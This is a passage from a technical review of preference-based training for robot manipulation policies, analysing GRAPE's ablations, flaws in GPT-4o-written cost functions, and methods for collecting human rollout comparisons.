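The step-by-step DPO baseline reached 33.73% on the same tasks, close to TPO with random success-failure pairs. On these figures, choosing which rollouts to pair improved results more than comparing whole rollouts instead of individual steps.

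The reliability of the smaller differences depends on the number of attempts, which Zhang and colleagues do not state for the simulated tests. The rate for every task is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 attempts. However, the evaluation commands in their released code run 50 attempts on the carrot task but only 20 on each of the other three familiar tasks. Twenty attempts can only give multiples of 5%, so a published rate such as 34% for putting the spoon on the towel can't have come from those commands unchanged.

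With 50 attempts per task, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about 2.4 percentage points. The full score's 8.5-point advantage over random success-failure pairs is well outside this noise, but the 1.7-point difference between the score without $R_{\text{ext}}$ and the score without $R_{\text{self}}$ is within it. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so this error doesn't include variation between runs.

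Adding the generated-cost term $R_{\text{ext}}$ to the other two terms raised success by 6.3 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. This is the most puzzling result, because under the printed weights the term should hardly ever have changed which rollouts were paired. Either the code gave the costs more weight than the formula does, or much of the gain came from differences between training runs. Training each variant a second time would help to distinguish these explanations.

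The variant without $R_{\text{self}}$ is easier to interpret because its score, $0.01\,R_{\text{ext}} + 2\,I_{\text{success}}$, always ranks a success above a failure and uses the generated costs only to break ties. If a task has both outcomes, the winner is the lowest-cost success and the loser is the highest-cost failure. The small weight on $R_{\text{ext}}$ does no harm, since even a small difference breaks a tie. This variant beat random success-failure pairs by 3.9 points, or 1.6 standard errors. That gain is probably the fairest estimate of what generated costs add to success labels, but it is suggestive, not conclusive.

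Scoring without $R_{\text{self}}$ is also a sensible default for a new set of pairs. It cannot produce the reversed pair in the example above, and it doesn't require balancing terms measured in different units. It may reduce performance, since the full score did better by 4.6 points in the experiment. But that advantage comes from a single comparison, and $R_{\text{self}}$ can make a failed rollout the winner of a pair.

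Removing $I_{\text{success}}$ reduced performance the most. On the printed scale, this variant ranks rollouts almost entirely by the probability the policy already assigned them, yet it still scored 4.8 points above SFT. The policy's confidence may carry some information about quality, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but a difference of two standard errors from one training run is weak support.

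The gains were also uneven across tasks. Six of the 19 tasks involved putting a carrot on a plate, and six involved putting a spoon on a towel. SFT succeeded in about 29% of attempts on each set. After training with the full score, the success rate rose to 49% on the carrot tasks but only to 35% on the spoon tasks. Most of the carrot gain came from better grasping, since the grasp rate on those tasks rose from 38% to 67%, while the share of grasps that led to success fell slightly. On the two tasks of stacking a green cube on a yellow one, that share rose from 39% to 61%, so the policy had also improved at placing the cube.

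### Further rounds of training

The full-score row in the table shows the policy's results after the first of three training rounds. Zhang and colleagues also report results from the later rounds for each group of tasks.

| Group of tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 43.0% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| New objects | 40.7% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| New sizes and shapes | 41.8% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
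| Reworded instructions | 47.0% | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Average | 43.1% | 44.8% | 44.9% |

The first round added 13.6 points to the SFT average, the second 1.7 and the third 0.2. The last two rounds together added less than one standard error. Performance with new objects did not improve after the first round.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that training was converging. The policy was still failing more than half the time, so it still had mistakes to learn from. If all starts were equally hard, five rollouts would still include both a success and a failure 93% of the time, so a lack of contrasting rollouts probably doesn't fully explain the shrinking gains.

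The likelihood term may have contributed. Training raises the probability of the previous winners relative to the losers, so similar behaviour tends to get a higher $R_{\text{self}}$ in the next round, even if the earlier preference was wrong. Training also changes the typical size of the log-likelihood, which can upset the balance that the researchers set from preliminary experiments. Recomputing the weights before each round could help prevent this and would take little compute.

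LIBERO showed a smaller effect. The preference-trained policy beat OpenVLA after SFT by an average of 2.7 points across four suites.

### Results on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on the 30 real-robot tasks, with ten attempts per task, using a Franka arm with a Robotiq gripper and the same object positions for every policy.

| Group of tasks | Tasks | SFT | SFT, then TPO with the full score |
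|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| New backgrounds | 5 | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| New backgrounds and distracting objects | 3 | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| New objects | 4 | 25.0% | 52.5% |
| Other actions, such as pressing and folding | 7 | 24.3% | 35.7% |
| Reworded instructions | 4 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| References to left and right | 3 | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| All | 30 | 32.3% | 50.3% |

Overall, the number of successes rose from 97 to 151 out of 300. This increase of 18 percentage points is more than four standard errors, so luck in the individual attempts is unlikely to explain it. The results for separate groups are much less certain. For reworded instructions, for example, successes rose by two in 40 attempts, and the grasp rate fell from 65% to 55%.

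The real-robot experiments did not include a policy trained with TPO on random success-failure pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 18-point gain came from the generated costs. Much of it could have come from the success labels and from training on the policy's own mistakes. Reproducing the real-robot labels would take some work, since Zhang and colleagues say their released preference-generation code supports SimplerEnv, with real-robot support to come later.

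The 51.79% increase on familiar tasks in the abstract of *GRAPE* is a relative increase. It matches a rise from 28.0% to 42.5% in simulation, or 14.5 percentage points.

### Generated rewards without pairs

Later comparisons do not establish what the generated costs contribute. The whole-rollout baseline of Xu and colleagues resembles the random-pair condition in the ablation, so its weak results provide little evidence about ranking by generated costs. Their own method does not test generated costs either, because it computes stage costs from fixed rules.

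*TGRPO* (2025) also uses a language model, but does not use preference pairs. It turns the language model's analysis of the task into a dense reward, which gives feedback during a rollout as well as at the end, and trains the policy on this reward with online reinforcement learning. The method builds on GRPO, which samples a group of attempts and judges each by how its reward compares with the rest of the group. *TGRPO* makes this comparison for both whole rollouts and individual steps.

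Unlike training on preference pairs, *TGRPO* also takes into account the size of the difference, so a rollout that narrowly beats the group average affects the update less than one that beats it easily. The paper reports better results than its baseline on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, and training two to three times as efficient as Zhang and colleagues' method. It attributes this efficiency to learning directly from interaction, without separate rounds of data collection and training.

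The drawback of online training is that nobody can inspect the labels before the policy learns from them. With preference pairs, an engineer can watch a sample of winners, notice that the costs favour a gripper that hovers over the bowl without letting go, and rewrite the cost function before training starts. In online training, the policy may find that behaviour and repeat it as long as the reward stays high.

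## What generated cost functions assume

Zhang and colleagues print the cost functions that GPT-4o wrote for one task, picking up a grape and placing it in a black bowl, so readers can check whether the code measures the right thing. There are three versions, for task completion, safety and efficiency, each with one short function per stage. Every function has a one-line description of its purpose, and in six of the nine functions the description doesn't match the code.

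### What the code measures

| Version | Stage | Described purpose | What the function computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Grasp | Align the gripper with the grape | Distance from gripper to grape |
| Task completion | Move | Distance from grape to bowl | Distance from gripper to bowl |
| Task completion | Drop | Grape rests in the bowl | Distance from gripper to bowl |
| Safety | Grasp | Approach the grape from above | 0 if the gripper's second coordinate is larger than the grape's, otherwise 1 |
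| Safety | Move | Grape is above the bowl | How far the gripper is inside a 10 cm radius around each obstacle keypoint |
| Safety | Drop | Approach the grape from above | 0 if the gripper's second coordinate is larger than the bowl's, otherwise 1 |
| Efficiency | Grasp | Align the gripper with the grape | Distance from gripper to grape, in whole centimetres |
| Efficiency | Move | Distance from grape to bowl | Distance from gripper to bowl, in whole centimetres |
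| Efficiency | Drop | Grape rests in the bowl | Distance from gripper to bowl, in whole centimetres |

In the task-completion version, the functions for moving and dropping the grape never use the grape's position. An empty gripper over the bowl therefore scores exactly as well as one that holds the grape. The cost also rises when the robot lets go and moves its arm away. Suppose the grape started 30 cm from the bowl, and compare three ways in which a rollout might end:

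| End of the rollout | Drop cost as printed | Drop cost using the grape's position |
|---|---|---|
| Grape in the bowl, gripper 20 cm above it | 0.20 | 0 |
| Grape still in the gripper, 5 cm above the bowl | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Empty gripper 5 cm above the bowl, grape where it started | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The printed function gives the highest cost to the only successful ending of the three. Replacing `end_effector` with `keypoints[0]`, the position of the grape, puts the endings in the right order.

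In the full score, the success label would usually keep the first rollout from being ranked too low. But the generated costs matter most when the success label doesn't distinguish between rollouts, and the printed code does badly in those cases. If all five rollouts fail, the drop cost doesn't separate a robot that carried the grape to the bowl from one that left it on the table. If several succeed, it favours the one whose gripper stays in the bowl. The grasp function doesn't help much, since a gripper that closes on air 1 cm above the grape gets a cost of only 0.01. A robot that narrowly misses the grape and then makes the delivery movements without it gets a nearly perfect score.

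The path cost in the efficiency version is also a straight-line distance to the target. No function adds up how far the robot travelled. A robot that goes directly to the grape and one that circles the table first both have a path cost of 2 if they stop 2 cm away.

This assumes that the program evaluates each function at the end of its stage. The functions take a single gripper position as input, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which moment they use. Adding up the cost over all steps would penalise slow approaches, so both the efficiency version and the task-completion version would reward speed.

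The safety code checks for an approach from above by comparing `end_effector[1]` with the same coordinate of the grape. Python counts from 0, so this is the second of three coordinates, and the check works only if that axis points up. Robot arms usually report height as the third coordinate, in which case the function checks whether the gripper is on a particular side of the grape. In many camera coordinate systems the second coordinate is vertical but increases downwards, so the function would reward an approach from below. Either error would be systematic, favouring the same wrong approach in every rollout.

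The obstacle function is weak by comparison. Its cost is at most 0.1 per obstacle keypoint, when the gripper is exactly at that keypoint, while an approach from the wrong side has a cost of 1. With equal weights and no tolerance, a robot would have to hit ten obstacle keypoints exactly to match the cost of one wrong approach.

The function also covers only one point on the gripper, so the arm or the carried object can hit something without adding any cost. Even the gripper can hit a 30 cm tall box without adding cost if the box's only keypoint is at its centre, because the top is 15 cm from that keypoint, outside the 10 cm radius.

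### Metres and centimetre steps

The task-completion version measures distance in metres, while the efficiency version divides it by 0.01 and rounds down. Ranking rollouts by one distance alone would give the same order with either version, except for ties caused by the rounding. But $R_{\text{ext}}$ applies an exponential to the costs, so the unit has a large effect. The figures below are for one cost with a weight of 1 and no tolerance.

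| Distance from gripper to target | $e^{-\text{cost}}$ in metres | $e^{-\text{cost}}$ in centimetre steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.78 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 5 cm | 0.95 | 0.007 |

Both results are close to 1 when distance is measured in metres and close to 0 when it is measured in centimetre steps, where a poor approach and a fairly good one differ by only 0.007. Three stages at 5 cm each give 0.86 in metres and about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in centimetre steps.

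The unit of distance also affects how costs trade off against each other. The cost of approaching from the wrong side equals that of one metre when compared with distances in the task-completion code, but only one centimetre when compared with those in the efficiency code.

Weights can correct this if someone notices it. A weight of 0.01 on the centimetre steps turns them back into metres. A weight of 10 on the metres spreads the two distances in the table much better, to 0.08 and 0.61. Tolerances also have units. A tolerance of 0.02 ignores the last 2 cm in the task-completion version, but in the efficiency version it only reduces a cost of 1 to 0.98.

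### Where the assumptions come from

Several of these faults come from the human-written prompt rather than from GPT-4o. The prompt's worked example, about putting a carrot on a plate, lists the distance between carrot and plate under "path constraints", which likely led GPT-4o to treat path cost as distance to the target. The example also requires the robot to approach the carrot from above in the drop stage, when it is already holding the carrot. The safety code repeats that requirement for the grape. The prompt also describes each position as an array of three numbers without specifying which one is height.

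The prompt's rules add assumptions of their own:

- Grasping must be a separate stage. This suits picking and placing, but not pressing buttons or knocking things over, which made up 5 of the 15 tasks in the real-robot preference set.
- Soft objects should not have path constraints. Keypoints on a towel shift as it folds, so the rule is sensible, but it leaves those tasks without a path cost.
- Functions should not contain "if" statements. The safety code does so anyway, and its cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the gripper moves by a millimetre.
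- Functions receive only the gripper's position and the keypoints. They can compute the tilt of a box from two keypoints, but they have no direct information about force, elapsed time or whether the gripper is open.

The cost format made more sense in its original setting, *ReKep*, where Huang and colleagues used it in a planner that supplied much of what is missing here. The planner has separate terms for collisions and path length, and it uses a grasp detector for grasping. It applies goal constraints at the end of a stage and path constraints throughout. If someone takes the cup out of the gripper, the planner goes back to an earlier stage. When computing the next movement, it assumes that a grasped object moves rigidly with the gripper.

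In a system whose planner checks that the robot still has the grape, bringing the gripper to the bowl is a reasonable stand-in for bringing the grape there. A program that ranks finished rollouts can't assume the robot still has the grape, because it also has to rank failed rollouts in which the robot dropped it.

The planner also treats a constraint as satisfied when its cost is zero or less. A distance reaches zero only if the gripper is exactly at the keypoint. When Zhang and colleagues use distances as scores, their hand-set tolerance therefore determines how close the gripper must be.

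Comments in GPT-4o's printed code state the assumption that keypoint 1 is the bowl and all later keypoints are obstacles. If the image models put two points on the bowl, the safety code could treat the second as an obstacle and penalise the robot for reaching the bowl.

Huang and colleagues take keypoints from visible surfaces, so the "centre" of a bowl may be on its rim. They also remove candidate points that are within 8 cm of another. The same filter could leave a grape next to the bowl with no keypoint. Zhang and colleagues use the same kinds of image model in part of their work but don't say whether they filter the points.

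The gripper also tends to hide small objects from the camera as soon as it grasps them. The corrected drop function uses the grape's position, so it relies on tracking the grape when it is hardest to see. That is still better than ignoring the grape, but an engineer should check the tracked positions against the video for a few rollouts.

Cutting rollouts into stages assumes that every rollout has all the stages. A robot that stops 10 cm short of the grape never moves or drops it. If the program assigns no cost to missing stages, this robot's total cost is 0.10. Another robot grasps the grape properly but stops 8 cm from the bowl and ends both later stages there. Each of those stages adds 0.08, so its total cost is 0.16 and it ranks below the robot that never touched the grape. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they score an incomplete rollout. The simplest remedy is a fixed cost for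 each missing stage, set higher than any cost a completed stage could plausibly have.

### Changing the objective

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different costs produce different behaviour. They lowered the tolerance on collision costs for a safety version and on path costs for an efficiency version. With one obstacle, for example, lowering the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the obstacle cost take effect when the gripper is within 9 cm of the keypoint instead of 5 cm. As before, they selected rollouts by the combined score and trained the SFT policy with TPO.

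| Policy on the real robot | Collision rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.33% | 142.32 |
| SFT, then TPO with safety costs | 29.84% | 146.11 |
| SFT, then TPO with efficiency costs | 58.45% | 125.79 |

The safety version succeeded in 54.31% of real-robot attempts, so it does not seem to have become safer by abandoning the task. In simulation, it succeeded in 37.00% of attempts, with a collision rate of 46.00% and an average of 74.49 steps. The standard version succeeded in 43.1% of attempts after one round, so if both figures cover the same tasks, the safety costs reduced success in simulation by about six percentage points.

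The comparison between the safety and efficiency versions is the most informative because both policies went through preference training and differed mainly in their cost functions. Their collision rates are 28.6 points apart. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many attempts these rates cover, and neither 29.84% nor 58.45% can come from exactly 300 attempts. With about 300 attempts per policy, the standard error of a difference would be roughly 4 points. The 28.6-point gap is far larger than that, but the rise from 53.33% to 58.45% could easily be chance.

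The efficiency costs account for less of the reduction from 142 to 126 steps than the table suggests. The standard version of the method, trained without the lowered path tolerance, already took 131.66 steps, so about two thirds of the reduction came without special emphasis on path costs.

Despite their flaws, these costs reduced collisions a lot, perhaps because a rough cost can still work if it correlates with what people count as a collision, as distance from obstacles probably does. The functions for other tasks may also have been better than the printed ones. Either way, the size of the reduction, like the ablation, suggests that the costs influenced the actual ranking more than the printed formula allows.

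### What inspection can catch

The main argument for generated cost functions is that people can read and edit them. For example, anyone can find the faults in the grape code by reading nine short functions. Nobody can inspect a video-scoring neural network this way. People can also replace one objective with another, and the collision rates suggest that this changes what the policy learns.

But the code has to be read carefully. The descriptions in the grape code sound right, and a reviewer who skimmed them would approve it. The amount of code also grows quickly. Fifteen tasks, each with three stages and three objectives, would need 135 functions, even with only one function per objective at each stage.

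People who write rewards by hand make similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found recurring faults. All eight author teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. Of the ten publications Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully specified the problem its reward was meant to solve.

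Booth and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designing rewards by trial and error can lead to overfitting and invalid task specifications. Tuning tolerances by hand carries the same risks. An engineer who adjusts them until the ranking of five rollouts looks right may choose values that suit only those five. A larger bowl or a different camera angle could then reverse some of the labels.

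One response is to trust the written reward less when the situation changes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Their method infers which objectives fit that evidence and plans cautiously in new situations. Their experiments suggest this reduces harmful side effects.

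A low-effort way to check preference pairs would be to have a language model write several cost functions for each stage, then discard the pairs on which they disagree. This would catch an isolated coding mistake, but not an error that the prompt introduces into every version, such as the confusion about path cost.

Reading a reward function also doesn't reliably show what behaviour it will encourage. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), checking this by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. A task with a grape and a bowl is much simpler, but robots still fail in ways a reviewer would not think of.

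The hardest scenes are also not always the best tests. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a fairly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a faulty reward that made the self-driving car crash. The study's method for choosing test scenes helped a simulated designer more than choosing them at random or by estimated difficulty. A set of test scenes for the grape code should therefore include an uncluttered table as well as a crowded one.

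### Would a newer model write better costs?

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current models write much better code and would probably be less likely to use the gripper's position when the description refers to the grape. But better coding helps less when information is missing. A model that isn't told which axis is vertical still has to guess it or request it, and one that follows the carrot example will still treat path cost as distance to the target.

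*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes specific ways that rewards written by language models become misspecified, and proposes a lightweight diagnostic procedure for finding these faults while refining the code. It also describes CARD, a 2025 method that refines reward code using feedback and an evaluation based on preferences between trajectories. GPT-4o had no such feedback when it wrote the grape code, because its prompt contained no rollouts.

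Using a newer model to score the video directly doesn't avoid the problem. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* also notes that its generated rewards generally lack a mathematical property that would make them safe to add to the task reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it potential-based shaping. The extra reward at each step must equal the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state. Without discounting, these changes add up to

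$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The standard guarantee is that such a term doesn't change which policy is best. For tasks that end, this guarantee requires $\Phi$ to be zero in the final state, so the term's total over an episode is $-\Phi(s_0)$.

Both members of a preference pair start from the same state, so a term of this kind adds the same amount to both and can't change their order. A cost that ranks one failed rollout above another therefore can't have this guarantee. It depends on a judgement about which failure is better, and an engineer has to check that judgement against what people want.

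*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function's preferences between sets of trajectories match a person's, and warns that the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect their real ones. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them.

A simpler version for cost functions is to show someone pairs of rollouts with the scores hidden and count how often the person and the code choose the same winner. The sample can't be too small. If they agree on 14 of 20 pairs, the rate is 70%, but its standard error is about 10 points, so the code might be only slightly better than a coin toss. With 70 agreements out of 100, the standard error is below 5 points. The sample should also include many pairs in which both rollouts failed or both succeeded, because the success label can't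 be used to rank the rollouts in those pairs.

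## Asking people to compare rollouts

An engineer can use a person's choice between two rollouts to check a cost function, or use it directly as the preference label. Using it as the label lets the engineer train for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips. The demonstrators used several grasps, and the resulting policy often squeezed the middle of the bag. A success detector would accept these rollouts because the robot picks up the bag, but the user wants the chips whole and prefers a grip on the edge of the packaging. A cost function for this preference would have to locate the edge of a crumpled bag, whereas a person can watch two rollouts and choose the better one.

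Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, call such wishes execution preferences because they concern how the robot performs a task, not what it achieves. Another example is a preference about how closely the robot passes an obstacle.

### From two clips to a training signal

The engineer first decides whether to show whole rollouts, a few seconds of each, or single images. The rater then sees two of them side by side and answers a fixed question, such as "Which grasp is less likely to crush the chips?"

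The interface should also let the rater answer "equally good" or "I can't tell". Otherwise, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the dataset records the guess as a preference. An engineer can drop pairs without a preference or train the model towards a preference probability of 0.5 on them, which pulls the two scores together. The second treatment is right only if the clips are equally good, so it's worth having a separate button for each answer.

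People's answers can train the policy directly through DPO if both clips show the same task from the same start. An engineer can instead use the answers to fit a separate reward model, which doesn't require a common start because it doesn't involve DPO's unknown normalising term. A reward model can also rank rollouts that nobody has watched, although it may be wrong about behaviour unlike any in the labelled clips.

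### A reward model from 1,024 comparisons

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) ran a pretrained diffusion policy in simulation and drew random pairs of states from its rollouts for a human annotator to compare. Because each state was a single moment, the annotator could express preferences about where the robot or a block should be, but not how fast or smoothly the robot should move. Chen and colleagues trained each reward model on 1,024 pairs, then fine-tuned the policy with reinforcement learning.

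In the first task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target while keeping its tool out of one corner of the workspace. The reported figure rises from 0% before fine-tuning to 100% after. This is presumably the share of trajectories that stay out of the corner. The text describes it as the share that enter, but that would mean fine-tuning taught the robot to enter the corner every time.

The other two preferences concerned stacking a red block on a green one. Training for a smaller horizontal offset reduced the final offset from 3.91 to 0.94 cm, and training for better alignment reduced the final angle between the blocks from 33.0° to 21.2°. A simulator can compute both quantities, so these experiments test the method on preferences that didn't need a human rater.

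Success in stacking rose from 88% to 92% with the first preference and 96% with the second, while success in pushing fell from 98% to 90%. All the rates are even-numbered percentages, which would fit 50 attempts each. In that case, none of the changes reaches two standard errors. The pushing rollouts also lengthened from 58 steps to 120. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the detour around the corner, but the learned reward also gave no credit for finishing the task.

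When people compare rollouts on only one aspect of behaviour, their preferences don't cover the rest. In Chen and colleagues' pushing task, raters judged only where the tool should be, so a penalty for moving away from the original policy had to preserve everything else it could do. Success dropped sharply when the researchers gave that penalty too little weight.

### Spending the labels on what the robot sees

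Twenty answers from people can be enough if the training procedure uses them well. Tian and colleagues argue that a conventional reward model needs many comparisons because it has to learn both which parts of the image matter and what the user likes. In one of their simulated tasks, a reward model trained on 150 rankings attended to the robot arm and the background instead of the objects.

Their method, RAPL, uses the answers only to adapt the image encoder, the network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The user ranks three videos $A$, $B$ and $C$ from best to worst. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst is:

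$$P(B \text{ closer to } A \text{ than } C) = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}$$

The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. After training, a rollout earns a high reward if its frames closely match those of a video the user likes. This assumes that good rollouts look alike. If a user is happy with a grip on either edge of the bag, the engineer should provide a reference video for each. In simulation, Tian and colleagues used ten reference videos and compared each rollout with the closest one.

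For the real-robot test, they trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks and asked an end user for 20 rankings per task. They then used the RAPL reward to generate 200 more rankings for DPO. The user graded the resulting behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of the objects. The table gives the share graded good.

| Preferred behaviour | Before | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Conventional reward model, 20 | Conventional reward model, 60 | DPO on 100 human rankings |
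|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hold the chip bag by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 attempts, each score has a standard error of about 0.12, so the single-task differences between RAPL and the 100 human rankings could be chance. Both average 0.67 over the three tasks. The conventional reward model with the same 20 rankings averages 0.27, which is no better than before training and about four standard errors below RAPL.

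Two details of the test may have inflated the scores. Tian and colleagues don't mention hiding from the user which policy was running. The robot also sampled 100 motion plans for each arrangement, grouped them and executed the most likely type, so a policy could score well even if a minority of its plans squeezed the bag.

According to Tian and colleagues, collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. Over an eight-hour workday, that is about 2.4 minutes per ranking, and much of that time probably goes into running the robot. RAPL still requires running the robot, because the reward model also needs rollouts to rank, although one set of rollouts can supply many pairs.

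Tian and colleagues measured the effect of fewer labels only in simulation, where a program with a known reward replaced the rater. The policy for a block-pushing task succeeded in about 70% of attempts with 150 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. With a conventional reward model and 150 rankings, the success rate was about 10% at most.

### Labelling demonstrations by style

People can also decide which behaviour is better before the robot moves. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) worked with garments, where people often find it easier to show how they want something folded than to describe it. People made the winners by steering a real robot through the preferred fold, while the losers showed a fold the user didn't want.

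Each preference had 60 winning and 60 losing demonstrations. For 20 of the winning ones, a person took over from a partly trained policy. Collecting demonstrations avoids the risk of a rater misreading a question, but it takes much more work than having a rater click on an answer. The losing demonstrations can take less work, since existing recordings of another folding style may be usable.

Moletta and colleagues compared several preference losses, including DPO and their own method, RKO, on trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. RKO labels demonstrations individually instead of in pairs and gives more weight to winners and losers whose camera images look similar. They report that policies trained with preference losses, particularly RKO, performed better and needed fewer demonstrations than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

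The ordinary policy learned only from the winners, while the preference methods also used the 60 losers. The comparison supports using losing demonstrations that already exist, but it doesn't show that recording 60 losers is better than recording 60 more winners.

In the paper's printed formula, the RKO loss falls as the policy's error on winning demonstrations grows. It should rise, so the sign is worth checking before implementing RKO.

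### Better in what respect?

It is hard to choose the better of two rollouts when each is better in a different way. Suppose a robot has to put toast on a plate. In one rollout it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Two raters may choose differently, and the same rater may choose differently on another day.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask raters to watch two whole rollouts side by side and compare them separately on qualities such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. For each quality, raters choose the left rollout, the right one or "equivalent". On the toast task, the raters named the qualities themselves. They gave 1,477 answers on 295 pairs and used 41 different labels, many of which could be synonyms.

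A vision-language model learns from these answers to score a video on any quality described in words. Torne and colleagues then add the scores to the policy's instruction, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: -2.1", and train π0.5 to imitate each rollout given its scores. This training doesn't require a preference loss. At test time, they put high scores in the instruction. Clumsy rollouts are useful because the policy learns from them what a low score means.

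The evaluation covered four real tasks, with 20 rollouts per task and method. One baseline imitated the demonstrations and any successful rollouts. Another used people's answers about overall quality, with roughly as many answers as the method that used answers about separate qualities.

| Task | Imitation of successes | One overall question | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate toast | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
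| Set the table | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Fold shorts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The cube task is an unfair test of the single question, because an overall score doesn't show which of three bowls the policy should use. Without that task, the averages are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.73. More than a thousand answers per task to the single, vague question therefore helped no more than success labels did.

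The vague question sometimes works about as well as asking about separate qualities. In a simulated task of putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order, the vague question led to 79% success, compared with 84% for asking about separate qualities and 9% for imitating successes. The difference between the two kinds of question was within one standard error.

Torne and colleagues fixed the list of qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks. Most of the evidence therefore supports asking several specific questions, and only the toast result comes from raters who wrote their own.

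Answering several questions about one pair also saves viewing time. Torne and colleagues found that raters were about 1.85 times as fast per answer this way. With five questions per pair, this implies that a rater spends about 2.7 times as long on each pair as with one question, but provides five labels instead of one.

An engineer who wants to use these answers for DPO still has to choose one winner per pair. A cautious rule keeps only pairs in which one rollout wins on every quality, but if the outcomes on five qualities were independent and never tied, only one pair in 16 would qualify. Ranking the qualities by importance, say hygiene before speed, keeps many more pairs and lets the engineer, rather than each rater, decide the trade-off.

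Hong and colleagues point out that some preference labels, such as "grasp low", describe a style without ranking it above alternatives such as "grasp high". If users will want to switch between the two, it makes more sense to name the style in the instruction than to train the policy to avoid one of them.

### Judging the result or the decisions

Even when raters answer a specific question, their choices can be interpreted in more than one way. Most reward models assume that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip. Their argument is the source of the objection that led Vatsa and colleagues to score actions by their advantage.

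Suppose a robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches a cup, and a rater compares two two-second clips. Both start with the gripper 10 seconds away from the cup. The gripper moves towards the cup in one clip and away from it in the other, but doesn't reach it in either. Each clip totals −2, so the usual model predicts that raters choose each one half the time.

Knox and colleagues propose using regret, which measures how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the same actions always have the same effects, the regret of a clip is

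$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$. At the start this is −10. The gripper that moves towards the cup ends 8 seconds away, so its regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. The other ends 12 seconds away and has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. The probability that a rater prefers the first clip is then $\sigma(4 - 0) \approx 0.98$.

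The usual model can even rank the wrong clip higher. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher total.

When Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a grid-world game, regret predicted them better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. A grid world is much simpler than video of a robot arm, and the regret model assumes that raters recognise good behaviour when they see it. That assumption is reasonable for picking up a cup, but less so for a task the rater has never done.

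The two models also treat luck differently. If a firm grasp slips by chance and a careless one happens to hold, a rater who judges results prefers the careless grasp, while one who judges decisions prefers the firm one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either and that training or the interface can influence which they do. The question should therefore make clear which to judge. For example, raters could be asked "Which robot handled the cup better?" to compare decisions, or "Which result would you rather have?" to compare results.

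Total reward and regret predict the same preferences if the two clips start in the same state, actions have predictable effects and both clips end in a final state, after which no more reward is possible. A rollout that hits the time limit doesn't meet the last condition, since the robot could have carried on. The choice between total reward and regret therefore matters for many pairs in which both rollouts failed.

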